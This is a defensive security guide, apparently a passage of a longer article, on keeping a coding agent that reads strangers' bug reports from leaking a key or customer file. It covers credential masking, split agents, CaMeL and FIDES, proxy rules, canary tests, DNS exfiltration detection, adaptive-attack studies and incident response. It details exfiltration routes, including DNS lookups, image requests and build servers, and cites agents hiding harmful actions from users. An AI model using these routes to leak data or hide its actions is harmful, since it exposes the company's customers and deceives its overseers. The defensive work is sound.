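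Claude Code can also mask a credential. Commands receive a placeholder, and the proxy replaces it with the real value in requests to approved hosts. The proxy must decrypt traffic to do this. Otherwise, the placeholder reaches the server unchanged and the login fails, but the credential stays safe.

Masking can still leak a credential if the administrator doesn't specify where the proxy may send it. By default, the proxy inserts the real credential in requests to every host on the allowlist. If the list includes a site where anyone can post, an agent might send the placeholder there and the proxy might replace it with the real credential. The administrator should name the one host that needs the credential and, if the proxy allows it, limit the replacement to the part of the request that normally carries it.

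Masking can also fail if the administrator's pattern for finding the secret within a file matches nothing. By default, Claude Code then issues a warning and lets commands read the whole file, but the administrator can set it to deny access instead.

Masking can't protect the customer file, but an agent rarely needs real customer records to fix a bug in the software that handles them. A developer could give the agent a file of invented customers in the same format, and step in herself when a bug appears only with real data. Stealing the invented file would do no harm, whatever the network rules allowed.

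### Separating the agent that reads strangers' text

If the real file is necessary, the company can split the work between two agents. One reads bug reports but can't read the key or the customer file. The other can read private data but never sees text from strangers. Neither agent then has both the hostile instructions and the private data. In 2023 Willison proposed a version of this design, called "dual LLM", in which a privileged model uses tools and a quarantined model handles untrusted content.

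The protection depends on what passes between the agents. Anthropic recommends that a sub-agent return structured facts instead of raw text, but warns that the main agent may trust the sub-agent's output more than the original web page. An injection that survives the first agent's summary could then become more persuasive. The example company could limit the first agent to a form with fixed choices for fields such as the affected component, software version and type of error. An attacker could still submit false facts, but would have no field in which to write an instruction.

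Such a form also leaves out the steps that trigger the bug and the exact error message, which developers need, because both are free text. The company could let the first agent reproduce the bug in its own container, with invented data, and write a failing test. A developer would have to read the test before the second agent worked from it, since comments or text in its code could also contain an injection.

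### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), makes this separation more precise. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, they describe a system that keeps a record for each piece of data and checks it before every action:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but no untrusted content, and writes a short program that calls the necessary tools.
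2. When the program needs information from an untrusted document, a quarantined model without tools extracts it.
3. An interpreter, ordinary software that runs the program, records where each value came from and who may read it. A value computed from two sources inherits the restrictions of both.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares these records with the company's policy and blocks the call or asks the user if the policy forbids it.

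Suppose a developer asks the example company's agent to summarise a bug report and send the summary to a colleague. The privileged model writes the program before the agent reads the report, so hostile text in the report can't add a step that opens the customer file. If the developer's own request involves the file, everything computed from it remains restricted to the company. The interpreter would then block posting the result in a public issue, whereas a domain filter would allow it because the code host is on the allowlist.

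CaMeL moderately reduces the number of tasks an agent completes on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates tasks such as handling email, making bank payments and booking travel while an attacker plants instructions in the data. In the revised version of the paper, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The first version of the paper reported 67% for CaMeL.

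CaMeL would probably limit a coding agent more, because the agent decides what to do next by reading test errors, and CaMeL's privileged model has to plan without reading them. Shell commands also make CaMeL's records of where data came from less useful. If a command can read a customer file, a cautious system must treat all of its output as customer data, even an ordinary test result. The agent could then share almost nothing outside the company without a person's approval.

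CaMeL also does not prevent some indirect leaks. For example, a program might repeat a harmless request once for each unit of a secret number, and someone who could count the requests would learn the number. Debenedetti and colleagues discuss such side channels and offer a stricter mode that reduces them. CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted, so it cannot detect when an attacker has tricked the user into typing the instruction, though the policy might still block the resulting transfer.

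*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a related planner called FIDES. FIDES labels data by confidentiality and trustworthiness, and enforces rules about those labels before the agent acts. Both designs need someone to write correct policies, which in a company with many tools is as much work as maintaining a network allowlist.

For now, the example company would gain more from using invented data and separate agents than from rebuilding its coding agent around CaMeL. CaMeL is better suited to an assistant that follows predictable steps, such as one that files invoices from email.

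### The example company's rules

Suppose the company keeps its present agent, and that commands can still read both the key and the real customer file. It can write these general rules:

1. The container can connect only to the proxy, which looks up a name only after approving it.
2. The proxy accepts only exact host names on port 443. It refuses numeric addresses and malformed names.
3. It decrypts each connection and refuses a request if the inner host name differs from the approved one.
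4. It treats a redirect as a new request that has to satisfy every rule.
5. If it can't decrypt or check a request, it refuses it.

The port has to be explicit because in some filters, including Claude Code's, an entry without a port permits every port on the host.

The next table lists the only requests the proxy accepts after these checks. The table applies when the code host also stores the public bug reports.

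| Sender | Host | Requests allowed | Credential | Size limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent program | Vendor's API | POST to the path for model calls, without options that make the vendor fetch addresses | The proxy replaces it with the company's | The most the model can read |
| Commands | Internal package mirror | GET and HEAD for approved packages | The proxy removes it | 300 characters per address; no body |
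| Commands | Code host | git downloads and uploads for one private repository | The proxy replaces it with a token for that repository | 100,000 bytes uploaded a day |
| Bug-report program | Code host | GET for issues in the company's public project | The proxy replaces it with a read-only token | 300 characters per address; no body |

The agent program, the commands and the bug-report program need separate sandboxes and separate connections to the proxy. If commands could use the agent program's connection, they could bypass their own shorter allowlist. Some products' proxies, including Codex's, block private addresses, so the mirror may need an exception.

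The git rule can't rely on the HTTP method, because git uses POST both to download code and to upload it. But the two operations use different URL paths, so the proxy can distinguish them. In the cloud version of Claude Code, Anthropic's git proxy, which runs outside the sandbox, also checks each push before adding the real access token. The example company could use a similar check to allow pushes only to branches whose names begin with "agent".

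Under the daily limit, an agent would need ten days to send an uncompressed customer file, but compression could shorten this to two or three. The limit would not stop the agent from leaking the key, which fits in any commit. It would also block a legitimate change that includes a large image or generated file, so a developer would have to upload such files herself.

These rules still let the agent put the key, or part of the customer file, in the private repository. Outsiders can't read it there, but employees and any outside app with access to the repository can. The vendor also receives whatever the agent reads, which the company has to accept or address in its contract.

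A more serious gap is that code the agent uploads may later run outside the container. Many repositories start an automated build after every push. If the build machine has open internet access, the agent can write a test that sends out the key, and the request never passes through the container's filter. The company should require a developer's approval before building the agent's branches, or run those builds behind the same proxy with no secrets available. It should also refuse pushes that change the build instructions.

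The same can happen after a developer approves the change. Code hidden in the finished product could send customer data from the company's production servers, which the agent never had access to. Only a careful review of the change, or an outbound filter on those servers as well, would stop it.

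## Testing the restrictions and watching for leaks

A filter that lets too much through causes no errors, and the agent keeps working, so nobody complains. To find such faults, the example company has to try to send out canary strings, which are harmless, unique markers planted for the test. If a marker turns up outside, the key could have left the same way.

### Setting up the test

The company registers a domain and runs a name server and a web server for it, both of which log every request. The domain should look ordinary, because models and filters may recognise well-known testing services. The company also opens second accounts with both the model vendor and the code host, to act as the attacker's. Each check uses a new 40-character hexadecimal marker, so that the tester can tell which route a marker took and no DNS cache holds an answer from an earlier check. The tester replaces the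 real key and customer file with invented data.

The tester first sends a marker to the domain from an unrestricted machine to confirm that her servers log it. If they don't, a marker missing from the logs in later tests won't show that the restrictions blocked it. She also confirms that the container can still download a package and clone the repository, since a container with no working network would pass every leak test.

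She runs most checks as ordinary commands inside the relevant sandbox, without involving the model. Only the checks on page fetching and images need the agent, and she openly asks it to perform them.

| Requester | What the tester tries | Expected result | Where she confirms it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands, through the proxy | Request a page on the test domain | The proxy refuses before looking up the name | Proxy log has a refusal; both test servers' logs are empty |
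| Commands, directly | Connect to the test server's numeric address | The container has no route | Test web server's log |
| Commands, by DNS | Look up a name that contains the marker | No resolver answers | Test name server's log |
| Commands, code host | Upload the marker with the second account's token | The proxy refuses | The second account |
| Commands, package mirror | Publish a package that contains the marker | The proxy refuses | The mirror and the public registry |
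| Agent program | Upload a file with the second account's API key | The proxy refuses | The second account |
| Bug-report program | Post the marker as a comment | The proxy refuses | The public bug tracker |
| Vendor's server | Have the agent open a page on the test domain | The tool is off | Test web server's log |
| Developer's browser | Have the agent include an image from the test domain | The browser doesn't load it | Test web server's log |
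| Messaging app | Post a link to the test domain | No preview appears | Test web server's log |
| Build server | Upload a branch whose tests contact the test domain | No build starts without approval | Both test servers' logs |

When requests pass through two filters in sequence, a blocked request shows only that at least one of them works. To test the outer filter separately, the tester can allow the test domain in the inner filter of a copy of the container and check that the outer filter still blocks it.

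The company should repeat the relevant checks after every change to the allowlist, the proxy, the agent program or its tools. It should also run them on a regular schedule, because a vendor can change its service without notice. AWS rolled back its first fix for AgentCore's DNS leak within 16 days, so a customer who tested only once, in early November, could have relied on an outdated result. The DNS and direct-connection checks take seconds, and a script can run them every day.

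### How a test can mislead

In the AgentCore case, the connection failed, so the isolation appeared to work, but BeyondTrust's server had already received the lookup. The last column of the table therefore matters more than any error message in the container.

A model's refusal can also look like a pass, even if the network filter would have permitted the request, as in Johann Rehberger's test of Claude. If the model refuses during a check, the tester should record the network rule as untested and try again with a plain command.

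The agent's account of its own actions is unreliable too. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which participants had to make an agent take a harmful action and, in most scenarios, give a final answer with no sign of it. They succeeded 8,648 times. Users could in principle find the action in the agent's tool history, but these histories are usually too long for a person to check.

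A proxy that searches requests for known secrets needs two tests, one with the marker unchanged and one with it altered.

### Defences that rely on the model or a classifier

A similar error affects research on prompt injection. Developers often test a defence against a fixed set of old attacks, but a real attacker can study the defence and adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences against attacks that adapt. Programs wrote a hostile text, then repeatedly measured how the defended system responded and revised the text. More than 500 people also took part in a competition to break the defences.

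Some of the defences target jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, but those against prompt injection did no better. Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text, had cut the attack success rate to below 2% in its designers' tests, but it let through more than 95% of the adaptive attacks. The success rate against a model trained to resist injections rose from 2% to 96%. Of four classifiers that screen text for injections, three missed more than 90% of the attacks and the fourth missed 71%. On a subset of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them.

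These attackers had advantages that a stranger filing a bug report would lack. Nasr and colleagues gave them ample computing time and, when attacking classifiers, the detector's confidence score after each attempt. The study shows that the defences can be broken, but not how much effort a real theft would take. Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks, but warn that success on fixed tests gives a "false sense of security".

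Newer models resist attacks better. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, so the organisers treat the results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But even at a 0.5% success rate, an attacker who made 200 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent.

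By autumn 2026, the best models had brought the success rate of attacks from this competition below 1%. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind asked whether that meant the problem was solved. They had 16 AI agents search together for a working injection, sharing notes and their best results, with up to 320 tries in each of 100 scenarios. With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, the agents failed in 66 scenarios when Argon was also the target, but in only 1 to 10 against each of the other six models, which were three older Gemini versions and three open-weight models.

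The attacker's strength made a large difference. Weaker Gemini models found virtually no successful injection against Argon in 150 tries, while Argon as the attacker succeeded in 13 scenarios within the same limit. A team that had tested only with the weaker models would have reported near-perfect resistance.

The study's results probably overstate the danger of theft for two reasons. Google's defences outside the model were turned off, and the attacker's goals were harmless tool calls, which a model has less reason to refuse than an instruction to send out a key. In a smaller test with those defences on, Kurakin and colleagues attacked the older Gemini 3.6 Flash and succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios, with at most 25 tries at each.

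Rules that limit an agent's actions have worked better than attempts to recognise hostile text. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences, five of which had stopped nearly all fixed attacks. Adaptive attacks got past four of those five, but not Progent, which restricts the tool calls an agent can make. However, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that confidence in such systems is premature, because their developers have also tested them mostly against fixed attacks.

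The same criticism could apply to the company's canary test if the tester tests only what is in her table. Someone who has read the proxy's rules should therefore spend a day trying to get a marker past them. After a fix, that person should test similar routes as well as the one that leaked, since Novee found a new way through each of Anthropic's successive patches.

### What to log

Canary tests find open routes, while logs may reveal that someone has used one. No single log covers every requester.

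| Record | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, tool calls and answers | The planted text and the commands the model chose | What a script did once it started |
| Proxy requests and refusals | Large uploads, unusual paths, attempts to reach unlisted hosts | Traffic that doesn't use the proxy |
| DNS lookups | Data in host names, even when no connection followed | Lookups by the vendor's or a messaging company's servers |
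| Company accounts at the code host and vendor | New repositories, comments, tokens and files | Anything in the attacker's own account |
| Managed browser's requests | Images loaded from unfamiliar hosts | What a permitted host does with the request |
| Build server's connections | Uploaded code that sends data from there | Code that waits until it reaches production |

Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* summarises guidance by Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They recommend sending every prompt, tool call and response to storage that nobody can alter, so that investigators can reconstruct what the agent did. But this log will contain customer records whenever the agent reads them. The company should write it from outside the container, let few people read it and delete old entries on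 a fixed date.

Rittenhouse and Johnson also advise collecting at least 30 days of normal activity before tuning detection rules, because systems designed to monitor people tend to flag a coding agent's ordinary work as suspicious. The riskiest agents keep running during that time. The company can set up its most useful alert without waiting 30 days, because its container needs only a few hosts and even one request for any other host is worth investigating. The company does need a baseline to judge whether an upload to the code host is unusually large.

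Decoys can reveal a theft even if nobody monitors the route the data took. The company can add an invented customer to the file, with an email address at the test domain. It can also leave a fake key in the container and set up an alert for any attempt to use it. A message to the invented customer would show that the file had leaked, though not how. Neither decoy would reveal a theft if the thief never used the data.

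### Why DNS monitoring can catch the file and miss the key

Many organisations look for data theft over DNS by measuring volume. *Information-Based Heavy Hitters for Real-Time DNS Data Exfiltration Detection and Prevention* (Ozery, Nadler and Shabtai, 2023) describes a detector that adds up the lengths of the distinct names requested under each registered domain. The detector raises an alert if a domain's total passes a threshold, and it resets the totals every 120 seconds.

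The most sensitive setting in their main test was 0.7 bytes a second, or 84 characters in each 120-second period, which is more than the 40 characters in the example company's key. The table applies three of their settings to thefts from that company. It counts only the stolen data, encoded in hexadecimal.

| Theft | Characters in two minutes | Threshold 84 (0.7 bytes/s) | Threshold 600 (5 bytes/s) | Threshold 33,000 (275 bytes/s) |
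|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key, one lookup | 40 | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Ten customer records, ten lookups | 2,000 | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Whole file, one lookup a second | 26,400 | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Whole file, ten lookups a second | 264,000 | Caught | Caught | Caught |

A patient thief could send the whole file at just under 0.7 bytes a second, but this would take about 33 days.

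Lower thresholds produce more false alarms. In a test on about 115,000 machines over six days, the 0.7-byte setting wrongly flagged roughly 430, the 5-byte setting about 120 and the 275-byte setting none. Detection rates ranged from 92% to 100% across the three settings, but each infected machine sent between 100 and 10,000 malicious queries. The experiment therefore did not test whether the method detects a theft that needs only one query. Ozery and colleagues estimate that up to three credit card records of 40 bytes each could leave before an alert, and the company's key is also 40 bytes long.

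A detector that judges each query separately could in principle catch the key. Ozery and colleagues tested one and found that, at a false-positive rate of 1%, it would produce over 40,000 false alerts a week on their network. At the strictest setting, it missed every machine infected with two of the three simulated attacks. One reason for false alerts is that legitimate software also puts data in host names. Antivirus programs look up file signatures this way, and a hexadecimal signature looks much like the company's key. *Detection of Malicious and Low Throughput Data Exfiltration Over the DNS Protocol* (2017) attributes most of its false alarms to such exchanges.

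Ozery and colleagues also ran their volume detector on real traffic from 753 organisations. It raised 17 alerts, and they judged 15 of them false. The other two involved real transfers of data over DNS, but neither was a confirmed theft. One came from a security company's simulated thefts and the other from a VPN service that sends its traffic through DNS.

For the agent's container, the company can avoid this trade-off between missed thefts and false alarms. The proxy should look up only a few exact names, so the company can set an alert for the first lookup of any other name, whatever its length. The company still needs volume detection for developers' laptops, which look up thousands of legitimate names.

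### Attempts and confirmed thefts

Two large searches of the public web give some idea of how often people plant injections. In April 2026, Google reported on a search of Common Crawl, an archive that collects two to three billion pages a month. Google's researchers looked for typical injection phrases, used Gemini to judge the intent behind each match and reviewed the results by hand. They found pranks, attempts to promote businesses and instructions meant to keep AI systems away. A small number of the injections tried to steal data, including one that was evidently the website author's own experiment. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't give the number of cases.

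*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya et al., 2026) reports 15,387 confirmed injections, most of them found among 1.2 billion addresses in the same archive. Only 13 were meant to extract data. Nine of these targeted the system's own instructions and four targeted secrets. Thousands of others came from website owners who wanted to protect their content or identify bots.

Khodayari and colleagues also tested how often models obeyed, in 5,200 trials with 13 models that summarised web pages. Smaller models complied in up to 8% of cases when they received the page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%.

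Both searches began with known phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions, so they could miss attacks that read like ordinary business messages, as the most effective ones in the disclosed cases did. This may partly explain the low sophistication that Google reports. Neither search covered private email, and Google's excluded most social media. An attacker who wanted the example company's key would be more likely to file a bug report than to put up a web page and wait. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that the security company Forcepoint published its own real-world examples in the same week as Google.

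An injection on a web page is an attempt, and a model that obeys it in a trial has not stolen anything from a real user. An author from the security company Sophos writes in SC Media that the best-known cases remain research demonstrations and that no widely recognised, enterprise-scale disaster has occurred yet. In a related incident, the criminals behind the malicious Nx packages did steal many developers' secrets, but they used conventional malware instead of planted text. The attack on Cline's workflow in February 2026 is closer to the example company's situation, because real attackers exploited an agent that read strangers' bug reports.

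The small number of known thefts is weak evidence that few have happened, because a key can be stolen through a single DNS lookup or image request, which may leave no record that the key's owner ever checks.

### First steps after a suspected leak

If a decoy raises an alarm or a log contains an unexplained upload, the company should act before it knows how much data left. Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend four measures at the same time, according to Help Net Security: revoke credentials and suspend sessions, block egress, disable the agent's tools while preserving its state, and restrict access to data while increasing logging. They also recommend automatic cut-offs that suspend an agent when it crosses a set limit, without waiting for a person to confirm. For the example company, the first steps are:

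1. Revoke the key at the service that issued it. Deleting it from the container doesn't stop a thief who has a copy.
2. Cut the container's network connection from outside and stop scheduled tasks. Turn off connectors and web tools on the vendor's servers separately, because the container's firewall doesn't affect them.
3. Copy the container's disk, the conversation and the logs before anyone restarts or deletes the session. Save the planted text as evidence, then remove it from the bug tracker so that no other agent reads it.
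4. Check the service's records for every use of the old key since the agent first read the planted text. Revoke any tokens or accounts that the thief created with it.
5. Search the code host and package registries for the stolen data and ask them to remove it. Assume that someone may already have copied it.
6. List every customer record the agent could read, including those with no sign of a transfer in the logs. Involve a lawyer at once, because the law may set a short deadline for notifying customers or regulators.
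7. Inspect the agent's memory and saved instructions. The Sophos author warns that a poisoned memory entry loads again in every session. Rebuild the container from a clean copy, close the route and repeat its canary check before reconnecting the agent.
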